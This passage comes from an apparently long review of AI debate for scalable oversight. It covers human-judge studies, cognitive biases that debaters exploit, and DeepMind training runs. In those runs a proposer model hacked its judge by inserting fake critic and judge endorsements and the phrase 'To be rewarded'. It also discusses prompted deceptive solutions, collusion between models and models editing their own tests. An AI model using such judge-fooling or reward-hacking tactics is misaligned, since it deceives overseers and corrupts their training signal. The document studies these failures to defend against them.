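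Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose by 7 points with debate and fell by 7 with consultancy, so about half of debate's final 15.2-point lead among them came from the harm consultancy did. Sceptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, and debate's final lead of 4.7 points among them was not statistically significant. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and puts debate's overall advantage at 4–10%.

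About half of the judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one when a consultant argued for it unopposed, so having an opponent clearly protected people from being misled. But no group read the sources the debaters cited without also hearing the arguments, and the judges may have needed the evidence more than the argument.

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* balanced its participants so that about half held a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one version of the experiment. Those who read a debate chose the true statement 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Among those who questioned a single consultant, the rate fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

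This is good evidence that debate can correct people, but the gain should be given somewhat less weight because the debate group started below 50% and would have improved even if everyone had answered at random the second time. The paper's title also compares changes in accuracy, while a developer choosing a judge would care more about final accuracy. Even Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy the debates lowered, ended more than 20 points above the people when it had no planted belief, and the other commercial models did even better. But these models mostly knew the facts already, and debate is meant for questions where the judge lacks that advantage.

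### How an average can hide the judge's errors

The same study shows why a judge's average accuracy can be misleading. The researchers planted false beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4 for half of the cases and true beliefs for the other half, so its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two halves.

| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Given a true belief | Given a false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
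| Before debate | 91.4% | 13.1% | 52.3% |
| After debate | 93.4% | 8.1% | 50.8% |
| Before consultancy | 92% | 11% | 51.5% |
| After consultancy | 75% | 21% | 48% |

Debate made the judge more settled in whatever it already believed, adding 2 points in the first group and taking away 5 in the second. The average fell by only 1.5 points, which hides this effect. Consultancy had the opposite effect and moved the judge much further, down 17 points in the first group and up 10 in the second, but its average also barely changed.

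A judge whose accuracy averages near 50% could be guessing on every question, in which case its verdicts would be noise and a model trained on them would learn little. A judge like the one in the table has a similar average, but it is right about nearly everything in one group of topics and wrong about nearly everything in the other. On a topic where the judge holds a false belief, the false answer would win about 92% of debates, so the model would learn to give it, and collecting more verdicts would reinforce the error.

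### Deferring to the model

Judges may also believe that the model they are judging is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was, then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always correct. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

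GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so their research left them no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

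An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to debate. It gave 192 people access to GPT-3.5, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who read them still did no better than the model. Each side had only one turn and could not reply to the other, and Recchia and colleagues warn that little can be inferred from their results about longer debates. Recchia also co-wrote *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

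Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The result had seemed encouraging. But on questions of academic knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

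That strategy can produce a high score without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions, and the model is right 70% of the time. Guessing the rest would give the person 65%. Deferring to the model on the rest gives 79%, which is better than either alone, even though the person has caught no errors on unfamiliar questions. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows. The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people may also send more messages when a question is hard.

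Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method outperformed judges using open consultancy with a frontier model. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it believes. This gap is serious for a developer because open consultancy is close to what a rater in ordinary RLHF already does, and debate's successes with human judges came in comparisons with consultants who had to lie half the time.

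### Blind spots a debater can aim for

A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to look for whatever sways the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four possible ways to do this on 369 people. In debates about four detective stories, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote either the honest or the dishonest side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to plant an idea early to anchor the judge.

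The rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used them, though no single trick had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the result overstates the effect of average rhetoric. But training also selects for what works, and here tricks selected for swaying model judges also swayed people.

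Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first for a given story, so some of that gap may come from the stories themselves. Overall accuracy was close to chance, far below what human judges reached in the reading experiments, where debaters could settle the question with a quotation.

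Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues that the structure of debate can make such weaknesses worse. In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, and at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March, he described how debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a later paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

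In some debate games, a critic chooses which part of a claim to dispute, so it can exploit a judge's consistent errors. Suppose an honest proposer splits its claim into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again, giving 1,000 small statements that a person could check. If people are consistently wrong about 1% of such statements, about ten of these will look false to them. A dishonest critic needs to lead the debate to only one of the ten, so a judge who is 99% accurate on average can still decide most of the important debates wrongly.

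This work does not show whether trained debaters would find these statements, because Liu's team wrote the tricks into the instructions and Voudouris's argument is theoretical. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimisation in general will concentrate a model's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

### How many verdicts a training run would need

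Human judges are also slow. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session they expected to last 15 minutes, including practice and questionnaires, and each session produced one verdict. A debate version of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, with its 31,000 prompts, eight attempts at each and one verdict per attempt, would need 248,000 verdicts. At the same rates, that would take 62,000 hours of judges' time and cost about $1.1 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but the delay is harder to accept because each update to the model depends on verdicts about its latest attempts. Even if enough judges were always ready, 1,000 updates at 15 minutes each would take more than ten days, and expensive hardware would be idle for most of that time. Current runs can be much longer, and one verdict per debate is too few when judges are right 60% or 70% of the time.

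Collecting human judgements can be impractical even for a small study. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that getting several human evaluations of each of its 60 debates was impractical, so it used a panel of models instead. The panel was unanimous only 38.3% of the time.

A judge model trained on human verdicts, as in the 2018 proposal, would avoid the wait for human judges. At the same rates, collecting one verdict for each prompt used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $150,000. People are therefore too slow to judge every debate, but that doesn't adequately explain why debate hasn't been used in frontier training at all.

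The larger difficulty is that a model that predicts human verdicts well will also predict the mistaken ones. If people favor the first speaker, an accurate model of them will too. Rahman's team asked GPT-4o to judge the same debates as their human participants, and it gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time. Giving it a participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 did not increase the agreement (66.1%), yet judges of this kind reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew their profiles, compared with 70.1% for people. A developer who wanted to use the more accurate judge could confirm that it was more accurate only on questions with known answers.

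RLHF has the same weakness, since its reward models learn from raters who like confident or flattering replies, but developers adopted it anyway. Biased human judges make debate less safe than it is in theory, but they are a reason to prefer RLHF only if debate makes the bias easier to exploit, as Voudouris fears.

### Better judges or different rules

Some of these errors look fixable. In their 2024 reading experiments, Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts in debates to the honest debater, who had often missed a quotation that would have settled the question. A stronger debater should miss fewer. In the detective study, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu's team suggests giving judges checklists and scoring rubrics, which have helped in courtrooms. Neither has been tested in debate, and similar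 guidance, Recchia's list of suggested questions, did not improve accuracy. Experts thought only 39% of those questions were likely to help a non-expert on the items GPT-4 had got wrong.

The evidence for using several judges is stronger. In the October study, voting in small groups, with more weight given to confident members, raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74%, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts.

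Voudouris also recommends juries, provided the jurors make different mistakes. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. But a debater looking for blind spots would look for questions that mislead most people. If each juror is right only 40% of the time on such a question, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and a larger jury does even worse.

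Changing the rules of debate might help when human judges make systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which. It therefore lets the critic overrule human answers on up to that fraction of questions, and the proposer wins only if its argument survives. In a simplified case with 40 human judgements and an ε of 5%, the critic could overturn two. A conclusion supported by 30 of 40 studies would survive, but a true conclusion that depended on a single experiment would fail.

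The post acknowledges that people may be wrong on 5% of ordinary questions but on far more of the strange ones that trained debaters would lead them to, so the 5% has to hold for the strange ones. A commenter asked how anyone could measure this error rate, ε, on questions without known answers. One reply was to pay for slower, more expert answers on a sample. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, which would base the allowance for human error on how much performance the developer can give up.

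## Training against a model judge, with and without an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using reinforcement learning to train a capable model against a model judge, first without and then with a critic arguing against the model. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge and became worse at mathematics. With the critic, it reached a slightly higher accuracy and stayed there.

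### The four set-ups

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. All the questions came from competition mathematics. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in an RLVR run that trained on them to provide an upper bound for comparison.

| Set-up | What the judge reads | Proposer's reward |
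|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | The solution | Share of the judge's votes |
| Critic added | The solution and a critique | Share of the judge's votes |
| Rebuttal added | The solution, a critique and the proposer's reply | Share of the judge's votes |
| RLVR | No judge | 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 |

The proposer and critic could reason privately before writing, but the judge saw only their visible text. None of the three could run code, search the web or use a calculator. The researchers instructed the judge to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, ignore persuasive language, and reject any solution that relied on an advanced published result without proving it. They also limited the length of the critic's visible text, because without a limit the critic exploited the judge too.

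The main comparison used three training runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with RLVR. The team tested rebuttals mainly with a weakened judge.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

When the proposer had no opponent, its reward rose throughout training, but its accuracy soon peaked and then declined. Kenton and colleagues write that a single policy learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

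To follow this decline, the team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right, about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the F1 score described earlier, and TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects. Suppose a proposer writes 100 solutions early in training and 100 more later on, and gets 70 right each time:

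| | Early: accepted | Early: rejected | Late: accepted | Late: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right solutions | 63 | 7 | 69 | 1 |
| 30 wrong solutions | 6 | 24 | 27 | 3 |

The judge accepts 69 solutions early on and 96 later, so the proposer's reward has risen sharply even though its mathematics has not improved. The judge's accuracy falls from 87% to 72%, only two points above what it would score by accepting everything. The decline is clearer in the MCC, which falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

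The judge's MCC can also fall without overoptimisation, because it depends on how many solutions are right. If the early judge kept the same error rates but the proposer got 90 solutions right instead of 70, the MCC would drop to about 0.56. In the DeepMind run, however, the judge's MCC fell while reward rose and the proposer became less accurate, so an improving proposer cannot explain the drop.

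### How the proposer fooled the judge

The proposer's most common trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who approved of its solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

One late solution answers a problem about how many orders a secretary could type the remaining letters in after lunch. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, the secretary types from the top of the pile, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon, so the correct count is 704.

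Most of the rest of the solution is invented reviews, in which a critic checks each step and "can't find flaws" and a judge praises the "good logic". The text ends by repeating "To be rewarded". The real judge restated the argument, checked that 2⁷ is 128 and accepted the answer.

During training, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the difference came from the proposer, which had learned to write solutions that led the judge to check them less.

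With a critic, the proposer did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge continued to work through the mathematics. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It derived a lower bound for one part and assumed that the bound could be reached. The critic objected that no three positive numbers satisfying the problem's conditions would reach it. The judge tried several ways to find the true minimum and failed, but it confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. It had correctly assessed a solution to a problem it had not solved, which is close to the goal of the 2018 proposal.

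### Two points at the peak

At its best, the proposer was right 72.6% of the time with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with RLVR. The team summarised the comparison as the share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR that debate closed:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage makes a two-point gain sound larger than it is, and small errors could change it substantially. If debate's true peak were one point lower, the percentage would be 23%. If the RLVR peak, which comes from a single run, were one point higher, it would be 37%. The team also acknowledges that its statistics treat several attempts at the same question as independent, which makes the difference between debate and RLAIF look more certain than it is.

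Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its highest point for the rest of training, while with the judge alone it declined. The researchers had to compare the proposer's answers with the correct ones to select the best checkpoint of each run and find the 72.6% peak. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward, which keeps rising, and would have no reason to stop there. Comparing the two methods at their peaks is therefore biased in RLAIF's favour.

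The advantage is smaller if experts can still grade a sample of answers, as in the work by Ye and Benton. With 500 graded answers, a developer could estimate an accuracy of about 73% to within roughly four percentage points. That would be enough to detect a collapse and return to an earlier checkpoint, though not to find the exact peak. A stable plateau is most valuable on tasks where nobody can reliably grade even a sample.

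Game theory also raises the worry that self-play might cycle between strategies without improving, leaving a developer with a poor final checkpoint. To test for this, the team had proposers from one stage of training debate critics from slightly earlier or later stages. Proposers clearly improved until about 40% of the way through the run and critics until about 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling. This is encouraging, but the stability may be partly because both players had stopped learning. The team does not know why debate levelled off below RLVR.

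### Tricks that work on every question

The team compared rewards on the training questions with rewards on new ones. With RLVR, the proposer did much better on the training questions. With a model judge, the difference was considerably smaller, with or without a critic.

The lone proposer had partly learned how to convince the judge, and that can carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical technique. A fake endorsement can go into any solution, while a technique for solving one kind of geometry problem may be useless for counting problems. A small difference of this kind is therefore less reassuring here than in ordinary machine learning, where it means the model has learned something general. When the team trained on only a fifth of the questions, RLVR generalised worse and the lone proposer began hacking its judge sooner.

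This result matters more to developers than the exact figures for mathematics do, because they train on many kinds of task at once. The team warns that even a fairly small number of exploitable questions could teach a model behaviour that spreads widely. Removing the worst tasks after an audit, as Anthropic did with its computer-use tasks, would help only if the developer found them before the model learned a trick it could use on other tasks.

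### The same failure in smaller models

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found independent evidence that a proposer with no opponent can overoptimise against its judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were right, much as before.

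The model was so inaccurate because Zhou had told it to answer without reasoning first, to leave plenty of room for error. A judge's approval rate can exceed the proposer's accuracy only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so the difference can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. If a proposer is right 72.6% of the time, for example, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 27.4 percentage points. When the models could reason, they were right far more often, and the difference after training was only 9 to 13 points. Judge overoptimisation could therefore be most severe on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where developers most need help with grading.

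Zhou repeated the training with rewards for correct answers to check that the judge's reward was responsible. The judge still accepted far more answers than were correct, but its approval no longer climbed, and accuracy rose slightly. When Gemma 3 12B replaced the Qwen model, judge overoptimisation appeared in only three of five runs.

Hacking can also arise when the judge isn't used in training. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) rewarded models using easy-to-compute proxies for a judge's criteria. The models learned to copy source text instead of answering, which cut their accuracy on medical questions from 0.51 to 0.21.

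### Weakening the judge

In most experiments with untrained debaters, longer debates helped little. The DeepMind team suspected this was because the judge, Flash Lite, could work out answers for itself. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, after which it could rarely solve a problem on its own.

The lone proposer fooled this weak judge faster than it had fooled the original one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy was lowest with the judge alone, higher with a critic, and highest with a rebuttal. Training against the weak judge with a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training against the original judge with only a critic. In preliminary runs with the original judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

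One debate from these runs shows how a reply can help. The proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic could not point to an error, so it asked the judge to look closely at a derivative in the solution. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and explained its purpose. The judge, which could write only a few sentences, confirmed the final answer and ruled for the proposer.

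This is the best evidence in the study that debate can compensate for a judge's weakness. But the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer's replies used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge still focused more on mathematical detail when it read a reply. The team tentatively counts the better verdicts in favor of extra rounds but is disappointed by the behaviour that led to them.

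The judge also started from a lower MCC than the original judge, but its MCC with a rebuttal fell at a similar rate to the original's with a critic. The team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting point. If so, developers should test whether a judge stays accurate over a long training run, since its accuracy on a fixed set of answers could be misleading.

### Instructions to give wrong answers

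The team also tested whether the reward could overcome bad intentions, though only ones set by a prompt. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, introduce a subtle error, and present the wrong answer as convincingly as possible. Early in training it often complied, sometimes clumsily. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." In another, it showed that its method did not work and then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway.

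Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but reached a similar peak, because the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The judge again remained more reliable with a critic than without one. The team then gave the weakened judge a critic that was also instructed to mislead it. This critic kept inventing errors, and the judge often accepted them, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in an ordinary debate.

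Proposers with no critic also recovered, which weakens the proposer's recovery as evidence for debate. With the original judge, a correct solution was probably easier to defend than a deliberately wrong one, so the reward favored honesty with or without a critic. Debate helped by delaying or preventing the hacking that came later. With the weakened judge, the proposer without a critic hacked more slowly when it had been told to give wrong solutions. The team thinks this is because it spent the first fifth of training learning to ignore its instructions.

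The researchers acknowledge that a prompt is also much easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training. Kenton and colleagues add that two already misaligned models could collude to deceive the judge, and the debate would then no longer provide an accurate reward. They rely on starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and rewarding them in a way that discourages collusion.

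### Remedies without an opponent

Debate would be less attractive if a simpler change to the grader worked as well. The DeepMind team tried two such changes. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and only the one it preferred received a reward. The researchers hoped that a wrong solution would be less convincing next to a right one. Instead, the proposer hacked this judge faster than one that graded solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

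In the second experiment, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them in order. Its accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that keeping to the format took up capacity the model needed for mathematics. They did not examine the transcripts of either experiment in detail, so the results are evidence only against these two designs, and improved versions might do better.

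Adding more judges does not necessarily help either. Zhou trained the Qwen model to give answers that three judges from different model families would all accept. The share of its wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. The judges shared many weaknesses, and the model learned to exploit them.

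Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the proposer's was far more effective. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. When Zhou used that version as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, although the model's accuracy hardly changed.

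The DeepMind judge tended to repeat the proposer's steps, so it might have benefited from the same change, which takes much less compute than training a critic. But the change works only if the judge can solve the problem. If a judge can solve only 60% of a set of problems, then on the other 40% it would reject every correct solution and reward any that repeated its own mistake, so it could not teach a stronger model to solve them. In Zhou's programming test, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one easier to fool. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly.

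A developer would therefore have little reason to prefer debate for moderately difficult mathematics. It could use RLVR on problems with known answers and, on the rest, a judge that solves the problem before grading. The case for debate is stronger when the judge is weaker than the model it is grading, or when there is no single answer to match. Zhou similarly describes debate as a separate and complementary mechanism.

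### Beyond mathematics

Those are also the conditions for which the DeepMind run provides the least evidence. A step in a proof can be checked against fixed rules, but a judge comparing two accounts of why a company failed has no such rules. The team expects persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones on such tasks. Kenton and colleagues plan to test "fuzzy" tasks next, and suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of the training, in place of correct answers. That would show whether the weaker judge was being fooled, provided the stronger one was not fooled by the same arguments.

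Testing on mathematics may have made debate look less useful than it is. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. A critic could therefore find a real error and still lose, and the judge might have to derive the answer itself to be sure. Pointing out the error could be enough on a task where the reasoning also counts. Because only the final answer was scored, the reported accuracies for both RLVR and debate include right answers reached by bad reasoning.

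The judge and the proposer also differed only modestly in ability. Flash and Flash Lite have similar designs and training data, so they probably share many assumptions about what a good solution looks like. A person judging a system far more capable than any human would face a different problem. If each generation of models judges the next, as the team expects, the gap would stay closer to the one they tested. But errors could accumulate over several generations, and the team could not detect that from a single run.

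The experiment also did not measure alignment in any sense broader than correct answers. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for cheating may carry that behavior into other tasks. A coding agent that repeatedly gains reward by editing its own tests, for example, might come to act as though the ends justify the means in other work. Debate could prevent this by catching the cheating before it earned a reward. To test that, researchers would have to compare how models trained with and without a critic behave on unrelated tasks, where no judge or opponent is checking them.

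## Fitting two players into training systems built for one policy

Reinforcement learning systems for language models mostly train one model at a time. In debate, a proposer and a critic learn together while pursuing opposite goals, and DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that a frozen critic is a poor substitute for one that keeps learning. Developers might put off debate because their software doesn't support it. The strength of this explanation depends on how much of an ordinary training step would have to change.

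### A step with one player

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, describe the step as the GRPO algorithm performs it. The program takes a prompt and the model writes a group of replies, eight in their experiments. A grader gives each reply a reward, r, which the program converts into an *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem, and a judge's votes give them rewards of 0.875, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.125. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. The update makes the first two solutions more likely and the last two less likely, and the program then moves on to new prompts.

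This simple procedure works because all four solutions answer the same prompt and the same grader scores them all. The model can write them at the same time, and their average reward is a fair standard for judging each one. If the average reward rises over many steps, the model has become better at getting high scores from the grader, whether or not its answers are more accurate.

### The same step with a critic

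With a critic, the turns have to happen in order, because the critic needs a solution to critique and the judge needs to read the critique. The program also has to choose which turn to train on, and Kenton and colleagues choose one at random for each question. If the program picks the proposer's turn, the model writes several solutions, and each receives one critique and a set of verdicts. If it picks the critic's turn, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it. Only the replies at the chosen turn contribute to the update, so about half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

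Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026, used a simpler arrangement. They ran eight complete debates on each question and trained both players on all of them. This wastes less text, but each of the eight critics attacks a different solution, so a critic's reward depends partly on which solution it gets. A careless critique of an obviously wrong solution might earn 0.9, while a careful critique of a correct one earns 0.3. DeepMind's method removes this noise by giving every critic in a group the same solution.

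The two roles also need separate averages. Suppose the proposer usually earns 0.7 and the critic 0.3. If the program compares every reply with the overall average of 0.5, an ordinary solution that earns 0.7 looks good and an unusually good critique that earns 0.4 looks bad. If it instead compares each reply with the average for its role, the solution gets an advantage of zero and the critique gets +0.1 (before dividing by the standard deviation). Wells and colleagues used separate averages for the two roles, and small tests suggested that this helped.

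Stronger evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, who trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. Their program kept a running average, b, for each role in each game:

new b = α × old b + (1 − α) × latest reward

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the average changes. Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to nearly none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. *MARSHAL* (2025) splits each batch by role for the same reason, so a developer starting now would not have to discover the problem or the remedy.

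Because the critic is also learning, the same solution may earn 0.75 against an early critic but only 0.55 against a later one. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) notes that a constantly changing opponent makes the training signal noisier. If both players change quickly, each may also spend much of its training responding to habits the other has already dropped. To keep the players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. This further slowed the proposer, which was already learning from only half the batch.

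### Win rates that hide progress

In debate, a developer can no longer track training progress by watching the reward. The hypothetical figures below show a proposer's win rate against critics from two stages of a training run.

| | Early proposer | Later proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 60% | 75% |
| Later critic | 45% | 60% |

Each proposer wins 60% of its debates against the critic from its own stage, so the reward curve is flat even though the other two results show that both players have improved. The curve could also be flat if neither player had learned anything.

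In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues' study of self-play, win rate was a poor measure of how much a model's reasoning improved. When their model played a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, it won 52.3% of games near the start of training, 51.7% after 128 steps and 50.9% after 384. Yet training raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less because it was learning to exploit one opponent.

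The DeepMind team could not tell from the ordinary reward when each player stopped improving. To estimate this, they also matched players saved 5% of the training run apart, a method called *cross-play*.

Cross-play requires no answer key, but the same judge decides all the debates, so a later critic may win more often either because it finds more errors or because it has learned to mislead the judge. A developer would still need some independent check of the answers, as with RLAIF.

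### One set of weights or two

The DeepMind team and Liu and colleagues each used a single model for both roles, which saves memory. But the roles may interfere with each other's learning, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The same weights have to get better at solving problems and at persuading a judge that solutions are wrong. This resembles the worry in the 2018 proposal that playing the game would use up capacity a model needs to know the answer.

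Separate models would avoid the interference but double the memory needed and require larger changes to the software. According to *Stronger-MAS* (2025), four widely used open training frameworks (TRL, VERL, AReaL and OpenRLHF) mainly support one policy that learns from one store of data on one pool of hardware. The *Stronger-MAS* system gives each model its own hardware and adds a router that sends each player's attempts to the right model for training.

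Developers can reduce the memory required. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a system that trains several models on shared processors without keeping them all loaded at once. *FlexMARL* (Jiang, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that moves a model's weights and training data structures to ordinary memory while the model is idle. Even for the largest model tested, moving them out and back took 11 seconds, and the system could do this while other work ran. Developers have also accepted similar memory use before. Older RLHF systems often trained a value network, a second network that predicts rewards. GRPO became attractive partly because it removes that network, so developers care about the memory.

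Sharing weights makes the software problem much smaller, because the training program can treat the critic's turn as another prompt containing the question and a solution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained a model this way in the standard VERL framework. The model wrote several solutions, the program put two of them into a new prompt, and the model considered both before writing a second round of answers. The program rewarded correct answers in both rounds. It did not reward defeating an opponent, so this was not debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, but it shows that software built for one policy can handle a second turn.

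Srivastava and colleagues avoid two-player training. In their system, several models discuss a question until they agree or take a vote, and a single model then learns to give the resulting answer. This keeps the ordinary training step but removes the opponent rewarded for exposing mistakes. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the training program rewards that answer.

### Waiting for the other player

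Some replies take much longer to write than others. In a simple two-turn system, every critic waits for the slowest proposer in the batch while expensive processors sit idle.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of delay in training a model to reconsider its answers to science questions after criticism. The ordinary method took 231 seconds per training step. Letting each answer move on to the second turn as soon as it was ready reduced this to 204 seconds. Also no longer waiting for the slowest answers reduced it to 191 seconds when the cutoff was 75% of the batch finished, and to 182 seconds when it was 60%.

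Stopping early lowered accuracy after criticism from 56.4%, when the system waited for every answer, to 55.6% with the 75% cutoff and 53.6% with the 60% cutoff. When an answer was unfinished, Xu and colleagues assumed the model had kept its first answer. A debate has no such default, because a missing critique can't count as an attack or a concession. The program could discard unfinished debates, but it would then lose many of the hardest problems, which tend to need the longest solutions.

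These timings are only indirect evidence about debate, because the criticism came from fixed templates and only one model was learning. In *FlexMARL*, several models learn, though they cooperate. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese retailer JD.com, trained teams of models to help merchants run their shops. The slowest interactions took nearly 170 seconds. When each model had a fixed share of the hardware, processors were active only 18.8% of the time during updates.

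A simple extension of single-model software took 914 seconds per sample on the merchant task. MARTI, an existing framework for several models, took 174 seconds, and *FlexMARL* took 126. Most of the slowdown therefore came from unsuitable software, and a developer could have avoided much of it by using an existing framework. Debate also has only two players and a fixed order of turns, so it should be easier to schedule than a system whose models call one another unpredictably.

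### What the extra turns cost

Wells and colleagues estimated the cost of their training run. They used a paid service to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. Each step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The proposer and critic each spoke twice and could reason privately before their first turn.

| Work in one step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
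|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts and earlier turns | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
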